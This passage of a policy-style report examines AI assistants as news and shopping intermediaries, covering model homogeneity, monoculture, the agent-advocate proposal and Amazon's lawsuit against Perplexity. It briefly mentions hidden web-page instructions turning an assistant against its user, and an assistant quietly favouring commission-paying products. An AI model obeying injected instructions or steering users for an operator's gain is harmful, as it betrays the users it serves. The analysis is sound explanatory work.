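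The May change came to light within a day or so because Grok's replies were so strange. A drop in the union's share of a briefing from 50% to 40% would not produce strange replies. Published prompts would reveal the change if the operator had made it in the prompt, but not if it had come from a new set of raters.

### How alike the models are

The main evidence that rival models resemble each other comes from Jiang and colleagues. They took 100 open-ended requests from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and had each model answer every request 50 times. They tested more than 70 models and analysed 25 in detail. They turned the answers into embeddings and scored the similarity of every pair. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Answers to unrelated requests typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

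Some of the overlap was word for word. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the companies may share sources of data or train on text that other models wrote, but the researchers couldn't check this because the companies keep the details secret.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that comparing answers with those to unrelated requests is too easy a test, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, the median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues had treated as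 a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but it is much smaller than it first appeared.

There is also no human baseline. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since Heraclitus, so human writers might favor it too. The researchers tried to check this with a small pilot study, but dropped it because they suspected that most of the "human" answers came from language models.

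Neither study measured political leanings, so a similarity of 0.8 can't go into the formula above as a correlation of 0.8. Two briefings on a strike could use nearly the same words and still blame different sides. For news, a more direct test is whether rival assistants cite the same outlets. The studies do show that buying from different companies, even in different countries, doesn't guarantee different answers.

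### What shared judgement costs

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that everyone can be worse off when they all use the same system, even if it is better than the alternatives. In the paper's model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available.

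Kleinberg and Raghavan consider two firms that each hire one person, in turn, from the same applicants, using either a shared algorithm or their own human recruiters. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from the same ranking, with the same mistakes, whereas its own recruiter would give it an independent ranking. They show that however accurate the recruiters are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use whatever the other does, even though the total quality of the two people hired would be higher if both firms used recruiters.

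The proof needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Common models of ranking satisfy both. The loss can occur even if nothing goes wrong and neither firm behaves badly.

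But the loss has a limit. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture is "not that bad" in this setting. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) explain that the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one self-interested firms reach, and the gap is usually much smaller. Raghavan co-wrote the original proof but now argues, together with Hedden, that monoculture is less harmful than its critics have supposed.

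But hiring differs from media because two firms can't hire the same person, so even firms with identical rankings have to go further down the list. Three assistants can all send the same article to ten million people. When choices aren't limited in the way hiring is, Hedden and Raghavan find a strong reason to prefer variety.

In one model, people choose repeatedly between two options of unknown quality and always pick the one that has done better so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, they may abandon it and never learn their mistake. If one system makes this mistake with probability p, then k systems that start with the same information but learn independently all make it with probability p^k. For three systems and a p of 20%, that is 0.8%. A new local newspaper whose first few stories disappoint readers might disappear from a shared recommender for good, but it would probably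 survive in at least one of three independent ones.

Hedden and Raghavan add that real platforms reduce the problem by deliberately trying out unproven items, and that rival algorithms make similar mistakes because they learn from overlapping data. These shared mistakes make variety less valuable than it is in the model, and they support the claim that several assistants with similar training offer little more protection than one.

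### How shared views could harden

This section has so far treated the models' values as fixed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when models learn from people who have learned from models. For example, a user tells her assistant that a strike will probably fail. The company trains the next version on conversations like hers, and that version tells her the same thing. She takes this as a second opinion, although it is partly based on her own.

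In their mathematical version, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate some quantity. Everyone keeps gathering sound evidence. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, and a weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The group settles on a false answer, with growing confidence, whenever

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

At or below 1, everyone reaches the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross that threshold. A country of millions would not cross it automatically, because people and systems tend to give each individual less weight as a group grows.

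Qiu and colleagues then simulated 100 people consulting an authority whose only information was those people's beliefs. On all four topics, opinions converged towards one extreme. The same small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played every person and the authority, so some of the agreement may come from that model's own tendencies.

Their evidence from real users is mixed. In a year of ChatGPT conversations from about 167,000 people, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time among those using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new model version arrived, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary.

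The equation has only one AI in it, but one company's model can pick up habits from a rival's through its training text. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Meta's Llama 3.1 will behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting, although Meta had nothing to do with Bing.

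*Gradual Disempowerment* argues more broadly that culture has stayed tolerable for people because ideas and stories needed human beings to repeat them, so those that badly harmed a community tended to die out with it. If AI systems write, select and pass on a growing share of culture, an idea may spread because models handle it easily, whether or not it helps people. This is a prediction, and Sydney did little harm. Companies now adjust their models to keep that personality from appearing, so they can remove a shared trait once they notice it and dislike it. But a shared habit of presenting the employer's side first might never embarrass anyone enough for companies to fix it.

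### Private stories with the same moral

Entertainment carries values too, and viewers are less likely to check a comedy for balance than a news report. Kommers and Holtzman (2026), in *AI as Entertainment*, argue that stories give people patterns for making sense of their own lives. They expect entertainment to become a major business for AI companies. They also point out that researchers already test models for cultural harms such as prejudice but have few ways to tell whether a story benefits people.

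Suppose an assistant writes a separate drama about a strike for each of a million viewers, setting one in a Welsh port and another on a space station. If the same model writes them all, most may still end with a decent manager and a decent union official reaching a compromise. Those viewers would absorb the same moral, but they couldn't discuss the plot at work because no two of them saw the same one. Critics can attack the politics of a drama the morning after a broadcaster shows it to everybody, but nobody can review a million private ones.

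Kommers and Holtzman accept that personalised stories could shrink the stock of stories a society shares, which they call "a bedrock of social organization". They also reject the easy answer of offering every kind of story and letting people choose. Pluralism matters to them, but something always determines which stories come first, whether profit, existing power or software design. In their view, a company that aims only for pluralism is avoiding responsibility for that choice.

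Kommers and Holtzman propose "thick entertainment", which leaves room for interpretation and sometimes challenges the audience. They argue that people will choose such work, and cite *Adolescence*, a Netflix series about a 13-year-old boy accused of murder that was among the most watched of 2025. Millions of people could also argue about it because they had seen the same series, which would not have been true of a personalised version. Kommers and Holtzman deliberately don't set a standard for what counts as meaningful. If they did, and every company trained its models to meet it, the models would share one more preference.

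### What users can change, and what they would want to keep

Defenders of today's assistants reply that users can ask for something different. Schaeffer and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this. They tried five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, one of which told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. All five made the answers more varied on most measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers they could classify to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise. Operators could add such wording themselves, so users wouldn't need to learn it. Jiang and colleagues would also change how companies train models, so that variety doesn't depend on the user.

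A user can more easily ask for an unusual metaphor than for a fact she doesn't know is missing. If she doesn't know that a union disputes an employer's figures, she won't ask for the union's. She can ask for the other side of the story, and a good assistant will probably give her one, but the same model selects what to present as the other side. She can also steer the model towards what she already believes. Qiu and colleagues warn that tailoring a model to each user only replaces a shared echo chamber with a separate one for each person.

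The other reply is that some shared values are good. If three assistants all give the correct date for an election, a correlation of 1 between their answers does no harm. But a user can't tell from the agreement alone whether the answers are correct. In Stucke's test, ChatGPT and Claude were both wrong about Charlie Kirk's death, so someone who had checked one against the other would have become more confident in a false answer.

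Accuracy doesn't guarantee balance either. Courier's briefing was accurate but left out the union. Three operators that all insist on accuracy could give the employer's side 60% of the coverage without publishing anything false.

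## The view that one loyal assistant would protect people

An assistant that worked only for the user could read the briefings of all three operators, notice how seldom they quote the union, and fetch the union's own statement. People who hold this view don't mind one AI choosing a person's media, as long as it works for her. They blame most of the harm on operators that also serve advertisers, shops or their other products.

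### Representatives and go-betweens

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar compare intermediaries by whether they represent one side or go between several, whose interests they advance, and how much they control the sides' dealings with each other. A lawyer, for example, should represent one client, while Amazon goes between buyers and sellers, takes a cut and sets the terms on which they meet. The researchers call an AI agent built on Amazon's pattern a platform agent. An agent advocate represents only the user. It would run on her own device or in an encrypted private cloud, so that she could see and control what it does with her data.

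These are the two ends of a scale, and Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect most agents to end up near the platform end. The large platforms already have the users and the data, and they want a return on the billions they have spent on models. Muse probably belongs near that end even if Meta keeps all its promises about ads, because it could change them.

An advocate could collect posts from several social networks into one feed, without the tracking or ads. It could set up a group chat for friends who use different messaging services, so nobody has to stay on a service just because the others do. It could also pay publishers by the article. Readers rarely do this now because deciding whether a story is worth 20 cents takes more effort than 20 cents is worth. The advocate could decide for them, and could read the story first and provably forget it if it wasn't worth the price.

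Relying on a loyal assistant is attractive because it doesn't require a court to define a market, as competition law does, or an official to decide what counts as balanced news, as media law does. A user who wants to hear from both sides of a strike can tell her assistant once, and it can check every report she gets from then on.

### From middleware to the end of the feed

Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, and several colleagues proposed a narrower version of this in 2020. They doubted that break-ups, data portability or privacy law would do enough to limit the political power of large platforms. They suggested letting each user pick an outside company to rank or label what she sees, and called such services middleware because the software would sit between the platform and the person. Facebook, for example, would still host the posts, but one user might choose a ranking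 service run by her union and another might choose one run by a newspaper.

Middleware works only if the platform hands over the posts and users bother to choose. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, more people may use feed controls if a service offers them at sign-up or after a major update instead of burying them in the settings. A personal agent reduces both problems because it can read the same screen as the user, and she can tell it what she wants in a sentence.

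The novelist Robin Sloan (2026) quotes a man who asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own computers, to tell him about new LinkedIn messages, except those from recruiters and marketers. The man no longer opens LinkedIn, and says he gets the use of the network without "the tax of the feed".

Eli Pariser, who coined the term "filter bubble" in 2011, expects many people to go the same way. The forecast comes from *After the Feed*, a 2026 report by New_ Public, which he co-directs, and he discussed it in Semafor's *Eli Pariser on the end of the feed* (2026). *AI may be the new gatekeepers* quotes the report's main claim, that agents are becoming "the new intermediaries for information about the world around you". In *We Don't Have to Build the Filter Bubble of One*, Johnson interviewed New_ Public's managing director, Angelica Quicksey, about the reasons. People will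 still scroll for entertainment, but they increasingly ask an agent what is happening and what to do about it. Bots, harassment and machine-made posts are also driving them away from the big platforms.

If Pariser is right that agents will replace feeds, someone will run those agents, and his forecast gives no reason to expect them to be loyal. Sloan thinks agents feel free of ads and tricks in 2026 because they are new, and he sees nothing built into them that would resist either. He remembers that Google felt just as clean and simple the first few times he used it.

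### What an advocate would need

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar agree that good intentions won't last without outside support. A small company could build an advocate on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but would then depend on a supplier that might change its strategy. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are safer. But in 2025 many of the leading ones came from platform companies such as Meta and Google, whose licences were likely to forbid uses that took revenue from their platforms. Others came from Chinese companies, which must follow the Communist Party's rules. The researchers therefore want democracies to pay for public models. They also want affordable computing power, because most people's own devices won't be able to run a capable agent for some time.

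They also propose common technical standards. Each agent would carry credentials that describe its abilities and tools and link its actions to an accountable person or company. Shared protocols would let agents from different makers communicate. Clearinghouses modelled on online payment systems would handle the agents' deals, look for fraud and collusion, and give people a way to seek redress.

Finally, regulators would stop platforms from shutting advocates out. They could ban platforms from blocking agents on pages that human customers use, and perhaps require platforms to offer authorised agents a direct data connection. Users could also take their data with them when they changed agents. The EU's order that Google open Android features to rival assistants is a step in this direction, but it covers the phone, not the shops an agent visits.

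### Two pairs of shoes and an 8% commission

The Center for the Digital Future's *AI double agents* suggests that the term "AI agent" is deliberately ambiguous, since an agent can be anything that acts or someone who acts for somebody else. Sally Hubbard, who wrote the Open Markets Institute's report on whom AI agents work for, starts from the second, legal meaning, which covers people such as estate agents. She treats the question of whom an agent works for as separate from alignment, which is about whether an AI does what people intend. A shopping assistant that favours its operator's partners may be doing what the operator intended.

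American courts often look to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. It requires an agent to act loyally for the benefit of the person she represents, called the principal. The agent may not take a material benefit from a third party in connection with the work, or use the principal's confidential information for her own purposes. The principal can consent to either, but only after the agent discloses the important facts. Software can't owe this duty, so a law that extended it to AI assistants would have to place it on the operator.

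Suppose the runner from earlier asks her assistant for shoes. Two pairs fit her equally well and cost $120 each. The maker of the first pair pays the operator an 8% commission, or $9.60, and the maker of the second pays nothing. Recommending the first pair might seem harmless, since she gets an equally good shoe either way.

One problem is that prices could rise. If the assistant always settles ties in favour of the maker that pays commission, the other maker will lose all of those sales until it pays too. Once both pay, neither has an advantage. Each would have to charge about $130.43 to keep $120 after commission, so the runner could end up paying about $10 more for the same shoes.

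Exact ties are also rare, because the assistant only estimates how well each pair fits. The operator has to decide how close two scores must be to count as equal, and it earns more if it allows a wider gap. Suppose fit is scored from 0 to 100, and the paying pair's score is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 points below the other pair's to 10 points above it. The table shows what happens over 100 such purchases if the paying pair wins every "tie".

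| Largest gap that counts as a tie | Sales of the paying pair | Operator's commission | Average loss of fit per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50 | $480 | 0 |
| 2 points | 60 | $576 | 0.1 points |
| 5 points | 75 | $720 | 0.6 points |
| 10 points | 100 | $960 | 2.5 points |

The operator earns 50% more by counting gaps in fit of up to 5 points as ties, while the average customer gets a shoe that fits less than one point worse, which she would never notice. These numbers are invented, and the choice would be less clear-cut in practice, but the operator has this incentive wherever commissions differ and fit is uncertain.

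A loyal assistant would have to ignore the commission. It could show her both pairs, ask about something it hadn't considered, such as colour, or pick one at random. The operator could also pass the $9.60 on to her. The first pair would then cost her $110.40, and the assistant could honestly recommend it as the better deal.

Disclosure is a weaker safeguard because "We may earn a commission" doesn't tell the buyer which shoes earn one, how much it is, or whether it affected the recommendation. Charging every seller the same 8% commission removes the reason to prefer one pair, but the operator still earns nothing if the best advice is to keep the old shoes and rest the knee for two weeks.

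OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and an operator that kept such a promise might satisfy the duty of loyalty in its answers. But if it chose ads using what the runner had said about her knee, it would be using her confidential information to make money. Under a strict duty of loyalty, it would need her informed consent, even if the ads were clearly labelled and well away from the answer. A subscription avoids most of these conflicts, but it leaves out people who can't or won't pay.

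### Amazon's fight with Perplexity

Even a perfectly loyal assistant can't compare products in a shop that blocks it. The AI search company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't allowed in the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself, which would have let Amazon block it. In a cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of hiding the agent and argued that a shop must be able to monitor agents to protect its customers' experience and private data.

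Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, and a similar California law. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity answered that Amazon was trying to suppress a product that undermined its advertising and upselling. Amazon also has its own shopping agents. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* describes Amazon's test of Buy For Me, a feature that buys products from other companies' websites while the customer stays in Amazon's app.

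In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon and destroy the data they had collected. Temporary stays kept the order from taking effect, according to Ballard Spahr (2026). On August 4 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned the order.

The decision depended on how Comet works, which *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains. The browser on the user's computer loads Amazon's page. The assistant sends screenshots of it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity itself never accesses Amazon's servers, as EFF, a US digital rights group, had argued in a brief to the court. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission. The judges held that the assistant is a tool, not a person, so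 the user is the one accessing Amazon. They also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice", as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports.

This reasoning favors an advocate that runs on the user's own machine. It may help Muse less, because Muse's browser runs in Meta's cloud, so Meta's computers contact the shop directly. The court also left in place its older ruling against Power Ventures, a company that combined people's social media accounts in one place, much as an advocate might. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but stresses that it is narrow. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds.

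Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, says Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The case is therefore back in the district court, without an injunction.

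The day before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and bypasses the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords. Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for an app that lists restaurants and takes orders for them, but it fits an advocate less well, because a customer who sends a friend to collect her dinner doesn't usually need the restaurant's consent.

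Amazon's contract is with its customers, and the appeals court noted that Amazon can still use its terms of service to control their access. Eric Goldman, a law professor who commented on McCarthy's article, asks how this affects people who use Comet. If the law holds the user responsible for what her agent does, Amazon could close her account or perhaps sue her.

The dispute also shows a problem with the plan for agent advocates. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar want every agent to carry credentials, because nobody can govern agents they can't identify. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, which is presumably why Perplexity refused to identify its own. Credentials will work only if regulators also limit blocking. A general right of entry, however, would let in Meta's agent along with the loyal ones. Regulators could limit that right to agents that accept a duty of loyalty, but someone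 would then have to check that they keep it.

Until the law changes, a loyal assistant that can't search Amazon should at least tell the runner so before she approves a pair of shoes from somewhere else.

### Loyalty to what she wants

A loyal assistant can still narrow a person's view. If the runner enjoys news that flatters her opinions and asks for more, the assistant serves her by supplying it. New_ Public shares this worry. Quicksey calls the danger the "filter bubble of one", whereas people in the older kind of filter bubble shared it with others. Johnson says it will happen by default unless somebody designs against it. Public Media Innovators, a newsletter for public broadcasters, adds that people once had to go to a search engine or a social network, whereas an agent's summaries could make them more passive.

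Supporters can answer that loyalty means serving a person's interests as well as her requests. A good lawyer tells a client when she is likely to lose. Similarly, a good assistant would mention that a union disputes the employer's figures, even if the user would rather not hear it. But this gives the assistant, or whoever trained it, some power to decide what is good for her. It is probably safest for the user to set the policy herself while she is calm, such as "always show me the best case against my view", and for the assistant to hold her to it later.

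Even a loyal assistant would have a duty only to its own user. People who care about media plurality want citizens to have some facts and arguments in common, and loyal assistants would have no duty to provide them. To address this, New_ Public proposes building many small online communities, owned by their members and linked by open protocols, with AI in the background as a kind of shared memory. People would have to run these communities, and Quicksey acknowledges that such work is usually unpaid and often ends in burnout.

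Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar concede that advocates won't solve every problem with AI agents, but they call advocates a Pareto improvement on the likely alternative, meaning that some people would be better off and nobody worse off. This is too strong, because a newspaper funded by advertising would lose money if advocates read its pages and skipped the ads, unless payments for single articles covered the loss.

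### How anyone would know

The runner can't tell whether her assistant has treated a 5-point gap as a tie. She can't judge from its manner either, since a disloyal assistant can be as friendly and helpful as a loyal one. The researchers themselves say that making an agent reliably loyal is far from a solved problem, even when its maker is trying. An agent may misunderstand an instruction, or follow it in a way the user would hate.

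Supporters reply that loyalty is easier to check in some designs than in others. If the model is open and runs on the user's device, an expert can look for hidden instructions and see what data leaves the machine. These checks won't explain every choice a language model makes, but they rule out a secret feed of commission rates. Outsiders could also test a closed assistant by listing two identical pairs of shoes, paying commission on one, and then switching the commission to the other. As with the strike coverage, they would need about 100 comparisons to spot a 60–40 split. The runner buys perhaps two pairs a year, so she couldn't run that test herself.

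A legal duty might restrain an operator even if its customers never notice anything wrong, because courts can order a company to hand over internal documents and give up what it earned by breaking the duty. Lawyers and financial advisers also know more than their clients, and the law relies on similar threats to keep them loyal.

### When the loyal assistant fails

An assistant that handles someone's news, messages and money is a single point of failure, however loyal it is. If it makes a mistake about a strike, for example, the mistake carries over to everything else it tells the user about it. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page and turn the assistant against the user without its operator's knowledge. The company behind it could also change. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar admit that the makers of advocates will face the same profit incentives as everyone else and may end up building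 platform agents of their own. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet have often failed.

They think the odds are better this time because a small company with a good model can build an agent that works across platforms, without persuading everybody to leave them. Amazon's lawsuit shows that the platforms won't make this easy. If an advocate turns against its users, data portability would let them leave with their history, provided they find out in time. Clearinghouses could catch some attempts by one agent to manipulate another, but not a misleading web page that an agent reads on its own.

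The user could also run a second advocate to check the first. How much that helps depends on how alike the two are. If their leanings had a correlation of 0.6, as in the earlier example of three channels, two advocates would protect her about as well as 1.25 independent ones. Public funding could make advocates more alike. If a government pays for one excellent free model, most small companies will probably build their advocates on it. They would be allowed to retrain it, but few may have the money or a reason to.

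## The view that the alarm is premature, and how people use assistants now

These worries concern people who leave most of their choices to one assistant, or to several very similar ones. Sceptics reply that hardly anyone does this yet. People still get news from many places, they can change assistants in minutes, and strong companies are competing to serve them. Sceptics also note that earlier warnings about filter bubbles went beyond the evidence, and they fear that rules written too soon will keep useful products from the public.

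Different people defend different parts of this case. ICLE doubts that AI will follow the path of earlier platforms. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, a survey of AI users, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) expect "competitive plurality rather than winner-take-all consolidation" among the most engaged users. A well-known review by media researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute found little support for the filter bubble hypothesis. Apple has blamed European law for holding back its AI features.

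### What people use assistants for

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. The number of people may be smaller. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a 2025 study by OpenAI and academic researchers, which counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie. Someone with two accounts, or who visits from a phone and a laptop without logging in, could count as two users. It isn't clear whether OpenAI still counts this way.

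Even an exact figure wouldn't show what people rely on ChatGPT for. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they ever used chatbots for various purposes. The table combines figures from Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), Good Morning America and The Next Web (2026).

| Purpose | Share who ever use chatbots for it |
|---|---|
| Searching for information | 42% of adults |
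| Tasks at work | 38% of employed adults |
| Fun or entertainment | 25% of adults |
| News | 13% of adults |
| Emotional support | 10% of adults |
| Companionship | 4% of adults |

About a quarter of adults use chatbots daily, and 4% use them almost constantly, according to Pew Research Center (2026). But a programmer who uses an assistant six hours a day may still get all her news from the radio. The figure for entertainment use is also hard to interpret, because it may include people who ask for a comic poem but don't let the assistant choose what they watch.

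The news figure could be too low, because someone who asks a chatbot why her train isn't running, and learns about a strike, may well report that as a search rather than as news. Using AI for shopping is more common. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that 60% of AI users turn to ChatGPT for shopping and 57% to Gemini, although asking for advice on shoes is very different from letting an agent buy them.

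### How many places people get their news from

Some of the sceptics' best evidence comes from Britain. Ofcom's *News Report 2026* found that 21% of UK adults had used AI tools for news in the past month. Online intermediaries, including social media and search engines, reached 73%, while 57% went directly to publishers' websites and apps. Only 5% relied on intermediaries alone. The average adult saw about 12 news sources a month, according to Telecompaper's *One fifth of UK adults use AI tools to access news*.

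People aged 25 to 34 use AI for news more than any other age group, and they also see more news sources than average. Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, reports that 37% of them use AI for news, and Telecompaper reports that they see 18 sources on average. This fits the claim that assistants add to people's other news sources without replacing them. It could also mean that people who like news try many ways of getting it.

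The international figures are lower because they cover weekly use. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and 1% call AI their main source. The most intensive news readers are more than twice as likely to use chatbots for news as people who get news once a day. Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) found no growth in the US, the UK, France or Germany. Social media and video networks now reach 54% of people with news, compared with 51% for publishers' own sites, so the shift away from publishers was well under way before many people used chatbots for news.

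Ponsford's figures also give a rough upper limit on how much news time an assistant could take over. UK adults spend 72 minutes a day on news, including 26 on online intermediaries and 8 on publishers' websites. If an assistant took over all 34 of those minutes, people would still spend more than half their news time elsewhere.

However, the count of 12 sources gives a headline someone saw once the same weight as a newspaper she reads every morning. It will also become less reliable as summaries spread, because a person who gets news from five outlets through one assistant may not remember any of their names.

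A widely reported figure makes people who get news from chatbots look less likely to click through to sources than they are. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* contrasts the 44% of users who trust AI news with the "only 4 percent" who regularly click through to the original source. That 4% is a share of everyone the Reuters Institute surveyed in 27 countries, including the 91% who don't use chatbots for news. Among those who do, the share is roughly four in ten. But people may overstate how often they click. The Pew study that Dragomir cites recorded what people did and found clicks on only 1% of visits.

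### Whether people use more than one assistant

Surveys and app data seem to disagree about whether people use more than one assistant. In Awan, Munaf and Noor's survey, 82% of respondents had used two or more assistants in six months. They recruited mainly through technology forums, and four in five respondents used AI every day, so the result describes enthusiasts. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June survey of 1,999 American AI users, weighted to match the wider population of users. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks. Zou works for Profound, a company that helps brands appear in AI answers.

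Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found much less variety on phones. It counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month. By that standard, 86% of American users had one chatbot app, 11% had two and 3% had more. The data would miss someone who uses Gemini on her phone and Claude in a browser at work.

These numbers are consistent because trying an assistant is different from relying on one. Most people have tried several assistants, fewer than half divide their tasks among them, and a small minority regularly open more than one on their phones.

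People have less protection against a one-sided news briefing than Zou's 43% suggests. Zou asked which assistant people mainly used for each of six kinds of task. Claude was the main assistant for a third of coding tasks but for only 7% of users overall. A woman who writes code with Claude and asks ChatGPT about the strike uses two assistants but gets her news from only one.

Some people compare answers on the same subject. *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study, describes a participant who pasted ChatGPT's answer into Gemini, asked it for supporting evidence, and took the result back to ChatGPT. This cross-checking helps less when both models make the same mistake, as two did in Stucke's test. It also takes more effort than most people will put into checking a news story about a strike.

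### How strong the competition is

ChatGPT's share of daily users in the US fell from 57% to 42% in six months, while Gemini's rose from 13% to 25%, according to EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share*. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that competition slowed ChatGPT's growth enough for OpenAI to miss its target date for a billion users.

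Owning a social network hasn't guaranteed success either. In Zou's survey, 77% of AI users had heard of Meta AI, but fewer than 1% used it as their main assistant, despite its place in some of the world's most popular apps. Apptopia found that Grok, which X promotes to its users, lost 28% of its daily American users between April and June. This is good evidence that a company can't turn its feed users into assistant users whenever it likes. But Zou's survey came before Muse, which does far more than Meta AI did.

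A market can change quickly and still be concentrated. In Zou's survey, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Gemini for 25%. The shares of all eight companies give an HHI of about 4,100. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

Google has gained the most. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* attributes much of the pressure on ChatGPT to rivals that own search engines, operating systems, office software and shops. Sceptics can fairly cite Gemini's growth as evidence that OpenAI faces competition, though people who fear monopoly would see it as a sign that distribution is starting to determine which companies win.

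### Memory, habits and defaults

Awan and colleagues call the cost of switching negligible, which is largely true for chatbots. Opening a new account takes a minute, and the free versions are good. Many people also stop using their chatbot. EMARKETER's report on Gemini puts the share who do (the churn rate) at 25% for ChatGPT and 36% for Claude and Grok.

Habit still has some effect. In Awan and colleagues' survey, people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had come to it from a competitor. Some of that gap may be selection, because people who started elsewhere may have had reasons to prefer another tool. Apptopia also compared how long people used their original app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a rival. In three of the four pairings it studied, they spent more time in the original app afterwards. In the fourth,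 ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT.

Data on how often people replace the assistant built into their phone are scarce, but economists have tested defaults in web search. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with American desktop users. When they required Google users to choose a search engine, Bing's share rose by only 1.1 percentage points, which suggests that most Google users prefer Google. But when they paid people to try Bing for two weeks, a third of those who accepted wanted to keep it. And when they changed the default to Bing, many users never changed it back.

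Sceptics can cite the first result, since it implies that a screen offering a choice of assistants would change little. The other two results fit their view less well. People's preferences depended partly on what they had tried, and many kept a default they hadn't chosen, even though switching was easy throughout the experiment.

Stored memory could make it harder to leave an assistant. One participant in *One Is Not Enough* stayed with Gemini for his hobbies because it already knew he was "crazy about birds", and he didn't want to teach another model. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts, on theoretical grounds and without data, that such memories will raise switching costs and concentrate the market unless people can take their history with them. Zou's survey so far suggests otherwise, because people who mainly used Gemini reported the lowest switching costs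 of any group.

A chatbot's memory consists largely of facts that a user could retype in an afternoon or ask the old assistant to summarise. A personal agent may also hold passwords, permission to spend money, connections to other apps and unfinished tasks. The runner could tell a new agent about her knee in one sentence, but she would also have to reconnect her email, approve a payment method and remember everything the old agent was doing for her. None of the surveys measured how much work it takes to switch agents.

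### What research on filter bubbles found

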